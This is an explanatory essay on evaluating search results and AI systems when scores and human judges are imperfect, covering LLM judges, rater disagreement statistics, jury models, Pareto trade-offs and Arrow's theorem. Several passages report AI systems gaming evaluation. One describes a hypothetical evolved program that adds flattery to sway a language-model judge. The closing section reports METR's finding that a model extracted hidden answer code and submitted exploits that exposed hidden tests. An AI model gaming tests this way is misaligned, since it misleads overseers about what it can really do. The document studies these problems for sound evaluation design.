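The gold model was not a person, and its preferences may have been easier or harder to learn than a person's. The answers were also text rather than programs. But the experiment isolates the cause, because the gold model stayed fixed and only the selection pressure on its imperfect copy increased. An evolutionary search can apply more pressure than this kind of selection, because it builds on each winner instead of generating every candidate from scratch.

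### Why Google advises against a live LLM judge

AlphaEvolve can include a language model's grades for qualities such as simplicity, but Google Cloud's documentation advises against letting a language model score the candidates directly while the search is running. Its grades take too long to produce, vary from one reading to the next, and are easy for a search to exploit. With a noisy score, a loop will keep some candidates that scored well by luck, as also happens with thousands of customer tests.

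A language model also reads everything in a candidate, including things unrelated to quality. An evolved program might contain the comment "Experts have already approved this design," which could not affect a formula based on clicks and errors. If the comment raises the model's grade even slightly, the loop will keep it and produce more like it.

Google Cloud's solution is to distil the judgement into a fixed function before the search starts, as in conjoint analysis. The function is faster and steadier than the judge, and people can inspect it. If the judge's preferences gave length a positive weight, someone can see that and remove it. But the function is still a learned score, so it can leave out something important, and a search can exploit the same gap in every generation. Distillation therefore deals fully with noise and cost but only partly with reward hacking.

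### Where an LLM judge is still useful

Human judgement is too expensive for most of the decisions in a long search. Expert reviews in GDPval took an average of 109 minutes and cost $86 each. At that rate, reviewing each of 6,000 candidates once would take 10,900 hours and cost about $516,000. An LLM judge that is right less often than an expert may still be the better choice for discarding the weakest candidates, especially if experts judge the rest.

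Language models can also read work that nobody would otherwise read. GDP.pdf requires 6,375 decisions to test one model, because each of its 1,275 criteria applies to five attempts. In an automated search, a language model can check every candidate for signs of cheating, as one did in the audits of GPU kernels, and pass suspicious ones to a person. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of that person's time but does not misdirect the search. The search should not receive the auditor's objections as feedback, for the same reason that it should not receive information about which hidden test a kernel failed.

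It also helps to give a language model only the questions that suit it. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses yes-or-no checks to judge things like whether a report used the right evidence and reached the right conclusion. It uses pairwise comparisons for depth of analysis and for presentation, because a checklist for these would either be very long or miss what matters. Neither method is necessary when a program can check the answer, such as the amount on an invoice.

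A team can test any such score during the search by showing some of the current winners to experts who have not seen the formula. Suppose the invoice formula predicts that experts will prefer the latest version to the original 90% of the time, but they prefer it in only 55 cases out of 100. The search has then raised the score by more than the experts' preferences justify. The team can add the experts' new choices to the data, look for the feature that the formula missed, and fit the weights again before continuing. GDPval suggests that each comparison will take an hour or more for substantial work, so 100 of them would occupy one expert for at least two and a half weeks, though comparing two invoice screens should take only a few minutes.

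## What does it mean when judges disagree about a result?

Expert verdicts on the winners of a search are useful only if someone can interpret them, and experts often disagree. Two professionals who judged the same work for GDPval chose the same piece 71% of the time, and METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human changes that their projects had already merged. Neither figure shows whether a judge was careless, the question was unclear, or the judges wanted different things.

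Suppose a clerk accepts a new invoice screen and an auditor rejects it. The auditor may have been tired and missed a link to the contract. This is noise, which *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines as a mismatch between the answer a judge gives and what the judge really thinks. Or the firm may have asked only whether the screen was "ready", which the clerk took to mean ready for a trial and the auditor, ready for every customer. Or both may have looked carefully and understood the question, but the clerk wants fewer clicks and the auditor wants to trace every charge. A second look would correct the auditor's slip, and a clearer question would settle what "ready" means, but neither would resolve a disagreement about what the screen should do.

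*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two ways a question can be unclear. It can be ambiguous, meaning the judge lacks context, or vague, meaning nobody has properly defined the concept. Telling a judge whether the screen is for new or experienced clerks resolves an ambiguity, but if the judge doesn't know what "ready" means, someone has to define it.

### What Cohen's kappa measures

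Researchers usually begin by counting how often judges agree. The raw count can be flattering, because two reviewers who accept nearly everything will often agree even if neither has read the changes. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 software changes and each accepts 60.

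| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A rejects | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 changes, so *p*ₒ is 0.70. If each kept the same acceptance rate but chose at random, both would accept 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the changes and both would reject 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so *p*ₑ is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.375. The reviewers achieved 37.5% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

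*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that chance agreement depends on how often each judge uses each label. If both reviewers accept 90 changes out of 100, chance agreement rises to 0.82. They could then agree on 84 changes and still have a kappa of only 0.11. A lower kappa in a second study may therefore mean only that the reviewers had fewer bad changes to reject.

Kappa can't show which reviewer is right. Reviewer A could be right about all 30 disputed changes, or reviewer B could, and the table would look the same. Both could also be wrong about some of the 70 they agreed on, because two reviewers can miss the same problems.

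Kappa also can't show why A and B disagree. The same table could result from random mistakes, from an instruction that is unclear about whether missing documentation is a reason to reject, or from A always objecting to long changes and B to undocumented ones.

Missing answers can look like disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a judge who named a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and links a substantial part of the apparent disagreement to the items this judge left blank. The paper recommends recording "no", "I can't tell" and a missing answer separately.

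### Asking the same judge again

The simplest way to detect noise is to give a judge the same items twice. If slips caused all 30 disagreements between A and B, and both slip equally often, A's second set of verdicts would match the first about 70% of the time, the same rate at which A matched B. If instead both reviewers repeat 95 of their 100 verdicts, slips can explain only about five of the 30 disagreements.

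Judges need time to forget their first answers before they are retested. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) retested people five months after they first rated ambiguous images numerically. The correlation between a person's old and new answers was 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different people. Dividing the second figure by the first, a standard correction for unreliable measurement, suggests that different people's stable opinions correlated at roughly 0.85. Much of the disagreement therefore came from individuals answering inconsistently, but some came from stable differences between people.

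Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put this reasoning into a formula. In their basic model, the answer that judge *i* gives for item *j* on occasion *t* is

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ,

where *μ* is the true value, *β* an error due to the item, *ρ* the judge's stable tendency and *σ* the noise of the moment. Say an invoice screen deserves 4 points out of 5. A misleading label costs it half a point with every judge, the auditor is always a point stricter than other people, and a bad day takes off another half. The auditor gives it 2. Repeating the judgement on other days would average out the bad day, and comparing the auditor with colleagues across many screens would reveal the strictness. But no comparison between judges can reveal the half-point that the screen lost with everybody.

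Chew and colleagues found evidence for all these sources of error in a real dataset. The basic model still assumes a single true value for each item, so it treats the auditor's strictness as an error even if the auditor has good reasons for it.

Language models can take the same test at little cost. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that LLM judges gave inconsistent scores from one run to the next, and that in the worst case the scores were almost arbitrary. A firm that compares one run of an LLM judge with one human expert could easily mistake this inconsistency for a difference of opinion.

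Where judges disagree can also help explain why. In every batch of a project to label the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a southern African language, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) attributes this to indirect criticism, which really does lie on the boundary between the two. But in the later batches, kappa fell because annotators confused all the labels more often, which suggests that they had begun labeling without paying much attention.

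Judges can also mark the evidence for their verdicts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses data in which some pairs of judges highlighted exactly the same words in a post, but one called the post hateful and the other merely offensive. Inattention is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both had found the same words. But each post had only three judges, and the data did not include their backgrounds, so the researchers could not tell whether the judges' thresholds reflected their culture or a personal reading.

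### Clarifying the question

If an unclear question caused the disagreement, a clearer one should reduce it. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested this by having people rate how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. The researchers measured how unsure each rater was about an item separately from how much the raters differed. When individual raters were unsure, the researchers added context. When raters were sure but differed, a new group discussed the item and wrote guidelines for it.

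Among the 10% of items with the most individual uncertainty, context reduced that uncertainty by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the 10% with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced it by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Most of the disagreement remained, but Chen and Zhang used a simple form of discussion and think a better one might reduce it further. Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments. People who know more about a comment may be surer of their opinions without agreeing on them.

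A firm that tries this should also have some disputed items judged again under the old instructions. A list of the most disputed items will always include some that seem more disputed than they are by chance, and judges will tend to agree more about those the second time even if the instructions stay the same.

Asking judges to explain their disagreements can reveal more than rewriting the instructions. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, compared their answers and classified the differences. They had first given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and identified answers that could both be right, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective, and the annotators usually accepted that the other person had understood both the comment and the instructions.

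*VariErr NLI* (2024) reports a similar exercise with 500 pairs of sentences. Annotators labeled whether one sentence supported the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained why. They then reviewed their own explanations and those of their peers. An average of 1.50 labels per pair survived self-review, and 1.28 survived peer review. If every disagreement had been a mistake, these averages would have been close to 1. But the review also found many mistakes, so not every unusual label is a valuable minority opinion.

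### Checking whether disagreement follows roles

If judges want different things, their disagreements should follow a pattern. Suppose A is responsible for security, and 12 of the 30 disputed changes affect who can see customers' data. If each objection were equally likely to come from A or B, A would object to at least 11 of the 12 only about 0.3% of the time. That result would be strong evidence that A applies a different standard to these changes.

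It would not show whether others in A's role share A's standard. To find out, the firm needs several people in each role to judge the results. METR could not tell for pytest, because a single maintainer judged every change.

Judges' roles and groups often explain less of their disagreement than one might expect. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much of the variation between annotators may come from individual reactions to particular items rather than from group characteristics alone. It may also be hard to guess which groups matter. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that demographic factors predicted disagreement about safety in the DICES dataset, but that the mental-health experts in its own study disagreed because they worked from different frameworks and norms. A firm that recorded only its judges' ages and job titles could miss these differences.

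### What an average hides

If ten judges all rate an invoice screen 3 out of 5, its average rating is 3. A second screen that five judges rate 1 and five rate 5 has the same average. All ten judges consider the first screen mediocre, while half consider the second excellent and half consider it terrible. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings spread around their average, is 0 for the first screen and 2 for the second.

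An automated loop that receives only the average cannot distinguish between these screens. If one judge changes the second screen's rating from 1 to 5, its average rises to 3.4. The loop will then choose it over a screen that nobody disliked, even though four of the ten judges still give the second screen the lowest possible rating. A later version could get a 5 from three of those four and reach an average of 4.6 while remaining useless to the last judge, who may be the only auditor.

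Averaging judges' scores reduces noise. If their errors are independent, the average of four judges has half the random error of one judge. But averaging the scores of forty judges drawn equally from two opposed camps only gives a more precise estimate of the midpoint between the camps. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that disagreement about the meaning of sentences persists as researchers collect more ratings.

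The simplest alternative is to report the distribution, such as "five 1s and five 5s". *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends publishing a measure of spread alongside any agreement statistic and checking whether particular groups disagree. Researchers can also use distributions to test an LLM judge. Suppose 60% of experts accept a change, while one model accepts it in every run and another accepts it in 55% of runs. Both models match the majority verdict, but their differences from the experts' "accept" and "reject" shares add up to 0.8 for the first model and 0.1 for the second.

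### Letting judges accept more than one answer

Most forms make a judge choose "yes" or "no" even when the judge thinks either answer would be reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this forced choice loses information that a firm needs to check an LLM judge against people.

In an example that follows Guerdan and colleagues' model, 35 of 100 people call a comment toxic and 65 do not. This could happen if all of them are sure. It could also happen if 20 are sure that the comment is toxic, 50 are sure that it isn't, and 30 think both answers are reasonable and split evenly when they have to pick one. If people may tick every reasonable answer, 35% tick "toxic" in the first case and 50% in the second. A website that removes a comment when at least half of its judges tick "toxic" would therefore keep this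 one in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the full pattern of which answers judges find reasonable from forced choices unless the instructions tell judges what to do when several answers seem right.

The published study tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The models gave both forced choices and lists of all reasonable answers, with ten samples per item. The researchers used various measures of agreement with people to pick the best judge, then checked how well each pick filtered content or estimated how common a quality was. Judges picked by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those picked by comparing complete lists of reasonable answers.

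An earlier version of the paper tested eight models as judges of toxicity. When the researchers allowed only one answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh. When they allowed several, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

These losses are partly hypothetical. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who had answered "no" would also have accepted "yes". They tried a range of probabilities based on the language models' own behaviour, which gave estimates from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. One forced-choice measure, which compares whole distributions, did nearly as well as the new method until this probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The study therefore shows that forced choices can lead to choosing a bad judge, but not how often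 this happens in practice.

A firm does not have to collect new answers for all its old data. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of answer for only 100 items worked almost as well as having complete lists. For new data, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" where possible, and otherwise letting people tick several answers, although this may take more effort per item.

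### Choosing whose verdict counts

A distribution shows how many judges objected but not who they were. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way for the user of a system to decide whose verdict should count. Its dataset contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4, and information about the 17,280 raters. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

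The model learns to predict how each person would rate a comment, rather than one typical answer for everyone. The user then chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median of these averages. It can also search for the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

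The same arithmetic would work for business software. A firm might block a release if a jury's average level of concern exceeds 1, with the model predicting 0.6 for each manager and 1.4 for each auditor. A jury of eight managers and four auditors averages 0.87, so the release goes ahead. Replacing three managers with auditors raises the average to 1.07 and blocks it. Comparing the two juries shows the managers and auditors that the release depends on who sits on the jury, which a single score would not show.

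Gordon and colleagues' jury model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one answer per comment. The standard model's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the jury model's errors were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.62. A version that knew people's groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from knowing the individual. Labelling a jury seat "auditor" therefore gives only a rough idea of how the person in it will judge.

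The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of annotators and changed 14% of the system's classifications. This shows that the choice of judges affects the results, but not that the new classifications were better. Someone still has to choose the jury, and a manager who wants a release approved could pick people who will approve it. The jurors' votes are also predicted by a model. A firm with a dozen reviewers could ask them directly, and would need a model only if its search produced more candidates than they could read.

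Chew and colleagues' work from 2026 can help a firm decide whether it needs something like a jury. They describe a basic model, a version in which the true answer may differ from judge to judge, and a way to assess which fits a set of judgements better. If the judges seem to share one truth, it makes sense to combine their answers. If they don't, the firm should keep the distribution of answers or model the judges separately. It can do this only if it has recorded who gave each answer.

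### When better instructions are enough

Disagreement is often a sign of bad instructions, and the firm should then write better ones and train its judges to follow them. In the repairs to SWE-bench Pro, for example, nobody had a stake in what a function was called, so stating the name removed a pointless source of failure. The annotators of *ToxiREX* and *VariErr NLI* also withdrew some of their own answers when they looked again, and there is no need to preserve disagreements that rested on those answers.

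But rising agreement does not prove that the instructions were the problem. A firm could tell its auditors to ignore whether they can trace a charge. Their verdicts on the invoice screen would then match the clerks', and kappa might rise from 0.375 to nearly 1, but the auditors still couldn't trace the charges.

To test for this, the firm can clarify the instructions and then ask the judges whether the screen satisfies the written rule and whether they would want the firm to use it. If the judges now agree on both, the old instructions were probably the cause. If they agree that the screen satisfies the rule but still disagree about using it, their dispute is now about the rule instead of the verdicts. Managers may have good reasons to impose the rule anyway, but they would be overruling the auditors rather than correcting a mistake the auditors made.

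Firms can also raise agreement by dismissing the judges who disagree most. This is reasonable if a judge fails the repeat test or has stopped reading the items. Otherwise the higher figure measures agreement on an easier problem. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* notes that after filtering out the judge who had left most items blank, the new agreement figure applies only to the remaining data and does not correct the old one.

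## How can results be compared when people disagree about the criteria?

When a clerk and an auditor want different things from an invoice screen, better instructions may not resolve their disagreement. The firm can still work out how much its choice of version depends on that disagreement, since some versions are worse by everyone's standards and others are best by many different standards. If the choice does depend on it, the people involved may still be able to agree on how to decide.

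### Why some disputes do not end

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie explains why some disputes about standards persist among reasonable people. He compares two claims about a picture. People who argue over whether it is painted in oils agree on what "painted in oils" means, so they can settle the matter by examining the paint. People who argue over whether it is a work of art may disagree about what a work of art is. Gallie calls ideas like art, democracy and social justice "essentially contested". He thinks that no argument can end disputes about them, but that each side can have "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence".

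His main example is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. Each team has its own style of bowling, based on speed, direction, swerve or spin. Nobody keeps score, there are no official judges, and the champions are whoever plays the game best. Every team needs some speed and some sense of direction, so the supporters value some of the same qualities, but they disagree about how much each one matters, and they all keep calling their own team the champions.

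Gallie describes an essentially contested concept as one that people use to praise an achievement with several parts. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders, and what counts as doing well can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. Each side knows that others use the concept differently and has some appreciation of their reasons.

"Good software" fits Gallie's description fairly well, though it is not one of his examples. Developers can admire a program for its speed, clarity or low memory use, and they rank these qualities differently. Their judgments can also change with circumstances, so code written to save scarce memory in one decade can look needlessly cramped in the next. The number of multiplications in a matrix method is not contested in this way, because it is a single quantity and stating it does not praise the method.

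Gallie considers the objection that the supporters are confused, because one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight. He answers that the supporters are arguing about the same thing if the teams' styles all derive from an exemplar, an earlier team or tradition that the supporters all accept as showing how to play. A firm can use this test. If the clerk and the auditor both regard last year's billing system as a good one but value different features of it, they have a real dispute about good billing. If the clerk admires a quick data-entry form and the auditor admires a complete archive, the firm may need two programs.

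Gallie also thinks argument remains useful. A brilliant match can give a wavering supporter a good reason to change sides, and supporters who stay can still recognise its merit. He hoped that people who accept that a concept is contested would argue better, because they would treat their rivals' views as useful criticism. But he admitted that they might instead give up on persuasion and try to silence their opponents. A mild version of this happens when a manager hears that quality is subjective and decides to count pull requests instead.

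### The definition inside a score

A score depends on a definition of what it measures, and people can dispute that definition even if the arithmetic is correct. Social scientists have long faced this problem because they measure things nobody can observe directly, such as social status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply methods from the social sciences to computer systems. They distinguish a construct, the idea someone wants to measure, from its operationalisation, the procedure that produces the number. Income, for example, is one possible operationalisation of social status, though it works badly for wealthy students, who have little income but good access to healthcare.

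A well-known case is COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This counts false arrests and leaves out crimes that never led to an arrest, so the score depends partly on how the police behave.

Journalists led by Julia Angwin showed that the risk-scoring program COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. Both sides had a precise definition of fairness, but a program generally cannot satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates.

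To see why, suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, the program flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, ten of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, four of them wrongly. The ten are 20% of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend, while the four are only 5% of the 80 in the second. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

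Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were really arguing about values. They want people to have that argument openly, because formulas hide the choice of values from the people it affects most. They also criticise a well-known fairness paper for relying on a measure of similarity "as agreed upon by society", since the hard part is getting society to agree.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to generative AI. They divide measurement into four levels. The table applies these levels to a program's maintainability, which is how easy the program is to change later.

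| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by code that is easy to look after |
| Systematised concept | The time a developer new to the project needs to make a typical change without breaking anything |
| Measurement instrument | A timed exercise in which ten new developers each make the same ten changes |
| Measurement | A score of 0.7 out of 1 |

Someone who thinks code only needs to be easy for its present maintainers, not for newcomers, will object to the systematised concept. Someone who accepts that definition may still object that the ten changes in the exercise are not typical. The firm can investigate the second objection by looking up what changes its developers usually make, but such records can't settle the first. As Wallach and colleagues point out, stating the definition separately also lets users and other non-programmers debate it, because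 they don't have to understand the evaluator's code.

A definition can also suit one purpose and not another. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a kitchen designer who sets the height of a worktop by the owner's standing height. The measurement may be accurate, but it is the wrong one if the owner uses a wheelchair.

### Three versions of one program

People who agree on how to measure each quality may still disagree about how much each one matters. Suppose a search produces three versions of a program, and the firm scores each from 0 to 1 on speed and maintainability.

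| Version | Speed | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Version C is slower and harder to maintain than A, so A dominates it, and B dominates it too. The firm can discard C without settling any dispute, because nobody who wants both speed and maintainability has a reason to choose it. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so together they form the Pareto frontier, the set of versions that no other version dominates.

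The usual way to choose between A and B is a weighted sum. If speed has weight *w* and maintainability has the rest, 1 − *w*, the scores are

A: 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.5*w*

B: 0.5*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) = 0.7 − 0.2*w*.

A wins if 0.7*w* is more than 0.3, which means speed must have more than 3/7 of the weight, or about 43%. A manager who gives speed 80% of the weight and a developer who gives it 50% both choose A. Their disagreement affects the choice only if their weights are on opposite sides of 3/7. People find it hard to state an exact weight, but here they only have to say whether speed deserves more than 43%.

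Sensitivity analysis means changing the uncertain inputs to see whether the result changes. The maintainability scores are probably the least certain. If B's score should be 0.6 instead of 0.7, A wins when speed gets more than a third of the weight. If it should be 0.8, A wins only when speed gets more than half. A developer who gives speed 45% of the weight would therefore choose A with the original scores but B if its score were 0.8. Repeating the timed exercise would be worthwhile for this developer, but not for the manager, who would choose A in every case.

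The effect of the weights also depends on the scale of each measure. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve's customers to rescale the measures to a comparable range before adding them up. A common method gives the best version 1 and the worst 0 on each measure. A's scores then become 1 and 0.25, and B's become 0.2 and 1. A now wins only if speed gets more than 48% of the weight, so the developer who gives speed 45% would switch to B, even though the programs and the developer's stated weights are the same as before.

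Rescaling even lets the useless version C affect the choice between A and B. C is the worst on both measures, so it sets the zero point of each scale. If the firm deletes C and rescales again, A scores 1 on speed and 0 on the other measure, B scores the reverse, and A wins only if speed gets more than half of the weight. Someone who gives speed 49% would choose A when C is on the list and B when it isn't. The firm can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example by giving 0 to the slowest response that its customers would tolerate.

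As with the retailer's ceiling on inventory, a firm can instead set a minimum for one quality and maximise the other. If maintainability must be at least 0.5, B wins because A fails. If the minimum is 0.35, both pass and A wins because it is faster. A minimum may be easier to discuss than a weight, since developers often know what they would not accept. But it doesn't reflect by how much a version passes or fails, and people can disagree about it just as they disagree about weights.

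A minimum can also select a version that no set of weights would. Suppose the search finds a version D, with 0.65 for speed and 0.5 for maintainability. No other version dominates D, but D never wins a weighted sum, because either A or B scores higher at every weight. With a minimum of 0.5 for maintainability, D beats B on speed and wins. A team that runs only weighted searches could miss a compromise like D.

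### Why more criteria make comparison harder

Dominance becomes rarer as criteria are added, which is a drawback of giving everyone with a concern their own criterion, though doing so may seem fair. If scores on different criteria are unrelated, the chance that a given version beats another on both of two criteria is a quarter. With ten criteria, the chance that it wins on all of them is less than one in a thousand.

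Adding criteria leaves many more candidates undominated. Among 1,000 candidates with random, unrelated scores, the average number undominated is about 7 with two criteria, 29 with three, 157 with five and 765 with ten. Real criteria are related, so the actual numbers will be lower when good qualities tend to go together and higher when they conflict.

AlphaEvolve can keep the best program on each measure, maintain a Pareto frontier and choose the parents of new programs from it. With too many measures, nearly every program can end up on the frontier. Being on it then barely helps to identify which programs are worth building on, and the search loses direction. Google Cloud therefore recommends three to five measures, so customers with more would need to combine or drop some.

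That advice is sensible for running a search, but following it means someone has to decide whose concern to leave out. If the auditors' ability to trace a charge is the sixth criterion, the firm can still use it as a guardrail.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Sometimes people can rank the versions but cannot give them meaningful scores. In that case they can vote. A majority vote works well for two versions but can fail with three. Suppose the clerk, the manager and the auditor rank three invoice screens, X, Y and Z.

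| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | X | Y | Z |
| Manager | Y | Z | X |
| Auditor | Z | X | Y |

Suppose a clerk, an auditor and a manager compare three versions of a system, X, Y and Z. The clerk and the auditor prefer X to Y, the clerk and the manager prefer Y to Z, and the manager and the auditor prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. An automated loop that keeps whatever a majority prefers to the present version could replace X with Z, Z with Y, and then Y with X. It would have recorded three improvements and returned to the version it started with.

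The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other way of combining rankings would do better. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he looked for a procedure that meets five conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If everybody prefers X to Y, so does the group.
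- No single person's preferences always decide the result.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of Z.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and at least two people. Majority voting fails to produce a ranking in cases like the one above. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking, always produces a ranking but breaks the last condition, because the point gap between X and Y can depend on whether somebody ranks Z between them.

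The theorem does not show that every vote will go wrong. Everyone who values speed and maintainability puts version C of the program last, so the vote is a choice between A and B, and no circle is possible. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that circles are also impossible if the options lie along a line, an odd number of judges vote, and each judge has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. The judges may well have such preferences if, for example, the invoice screens range from very quick to very thorough.

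The theorem also doesn't apply to all scores, because Arrow assumed that people submit only rankings. He left out the strength of their preferences because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner judging what is best for society may need such comparisons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. A firm could learn more than it would from a ranking by asking its judges to grade each screen "unacceptable", "usable" or "good", but it would have to assume that the clerk and the auditor mean roughly the same thing by "usable".

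The theorem also leaves open which condition to give up, and the choice can decide the winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which three voting rules produce different rankings from the same votes. The Borda count puts option C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle, puts B first. Someone who saw the votes before choosing the rule could therefore decide which option wins.

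### Benchmarks as elections

AI benchmarks often combine several tasks or measures into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the models are the candidates and the tasks are the voters. They use Arrow's theorem to show that when a benchmark combines rankings from different tasks, adding irrelevant models can change how the others rank. They also found that the more a benchmark's tasks disagreed about the models, the more sensitive its overall ranking was to trivial changes.

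Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat measures as the voters instead. They used published results for 23 language models, now rather old, on MMLU, a test with questions in 57 subjects. One of the circles they found was in formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
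| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The researchers searched combinations of models and measures and found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Ranking the models by their average place avoids circles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. On world history, Claude 3 Opus was third among 15 models and GPT-3.5 was fifth. When the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude 3 Opus down the ranking for time. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

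These counts show that the problems can arise in most subjects, but not how often they arise in a typical comparison. In their main test, Gordienko and colleagues applied majority voting to many small groups of models and measures. The resulting ranking was consistent in about 94% of cases, while about 67% would be expected if the measures ranked the models at random. When the three voting measures all assessed accuracy, the ranking was always consistent. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it was consistent in 81% of cases.

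The perfect result for accuracy is less significant than it seems, because the four measures were slightly different ways of checking whether an answer was right, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Adding another such measure to a benchmark gives accuracy more weight, so whoever selects the measures also decides how much accuracy counts.

When a majority vote does not give a full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, they recommend a shortlist made up of the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Majority voting produced a full ranking on 40 datasets and only a single winner on another 21. Of the remaining 19, 18 had a shortlist that excluded at least one model. A firm usually needs to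 know only which version to install, so it could often do without a full ranking.

They also redrew the test questions at random to check how much the results depended on which questions were included. The original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples on average, while the full ranking stayed the same in 76%. The winner is therefore somewhat safer to report than the order of the models below it.

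### One model with three time horizons

When people cannot agree on a rule, evaluators can publish the result under each rival rule. METR (2026) did this in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it submitted exploits that revealed hidden tests.

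| How METR counted a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

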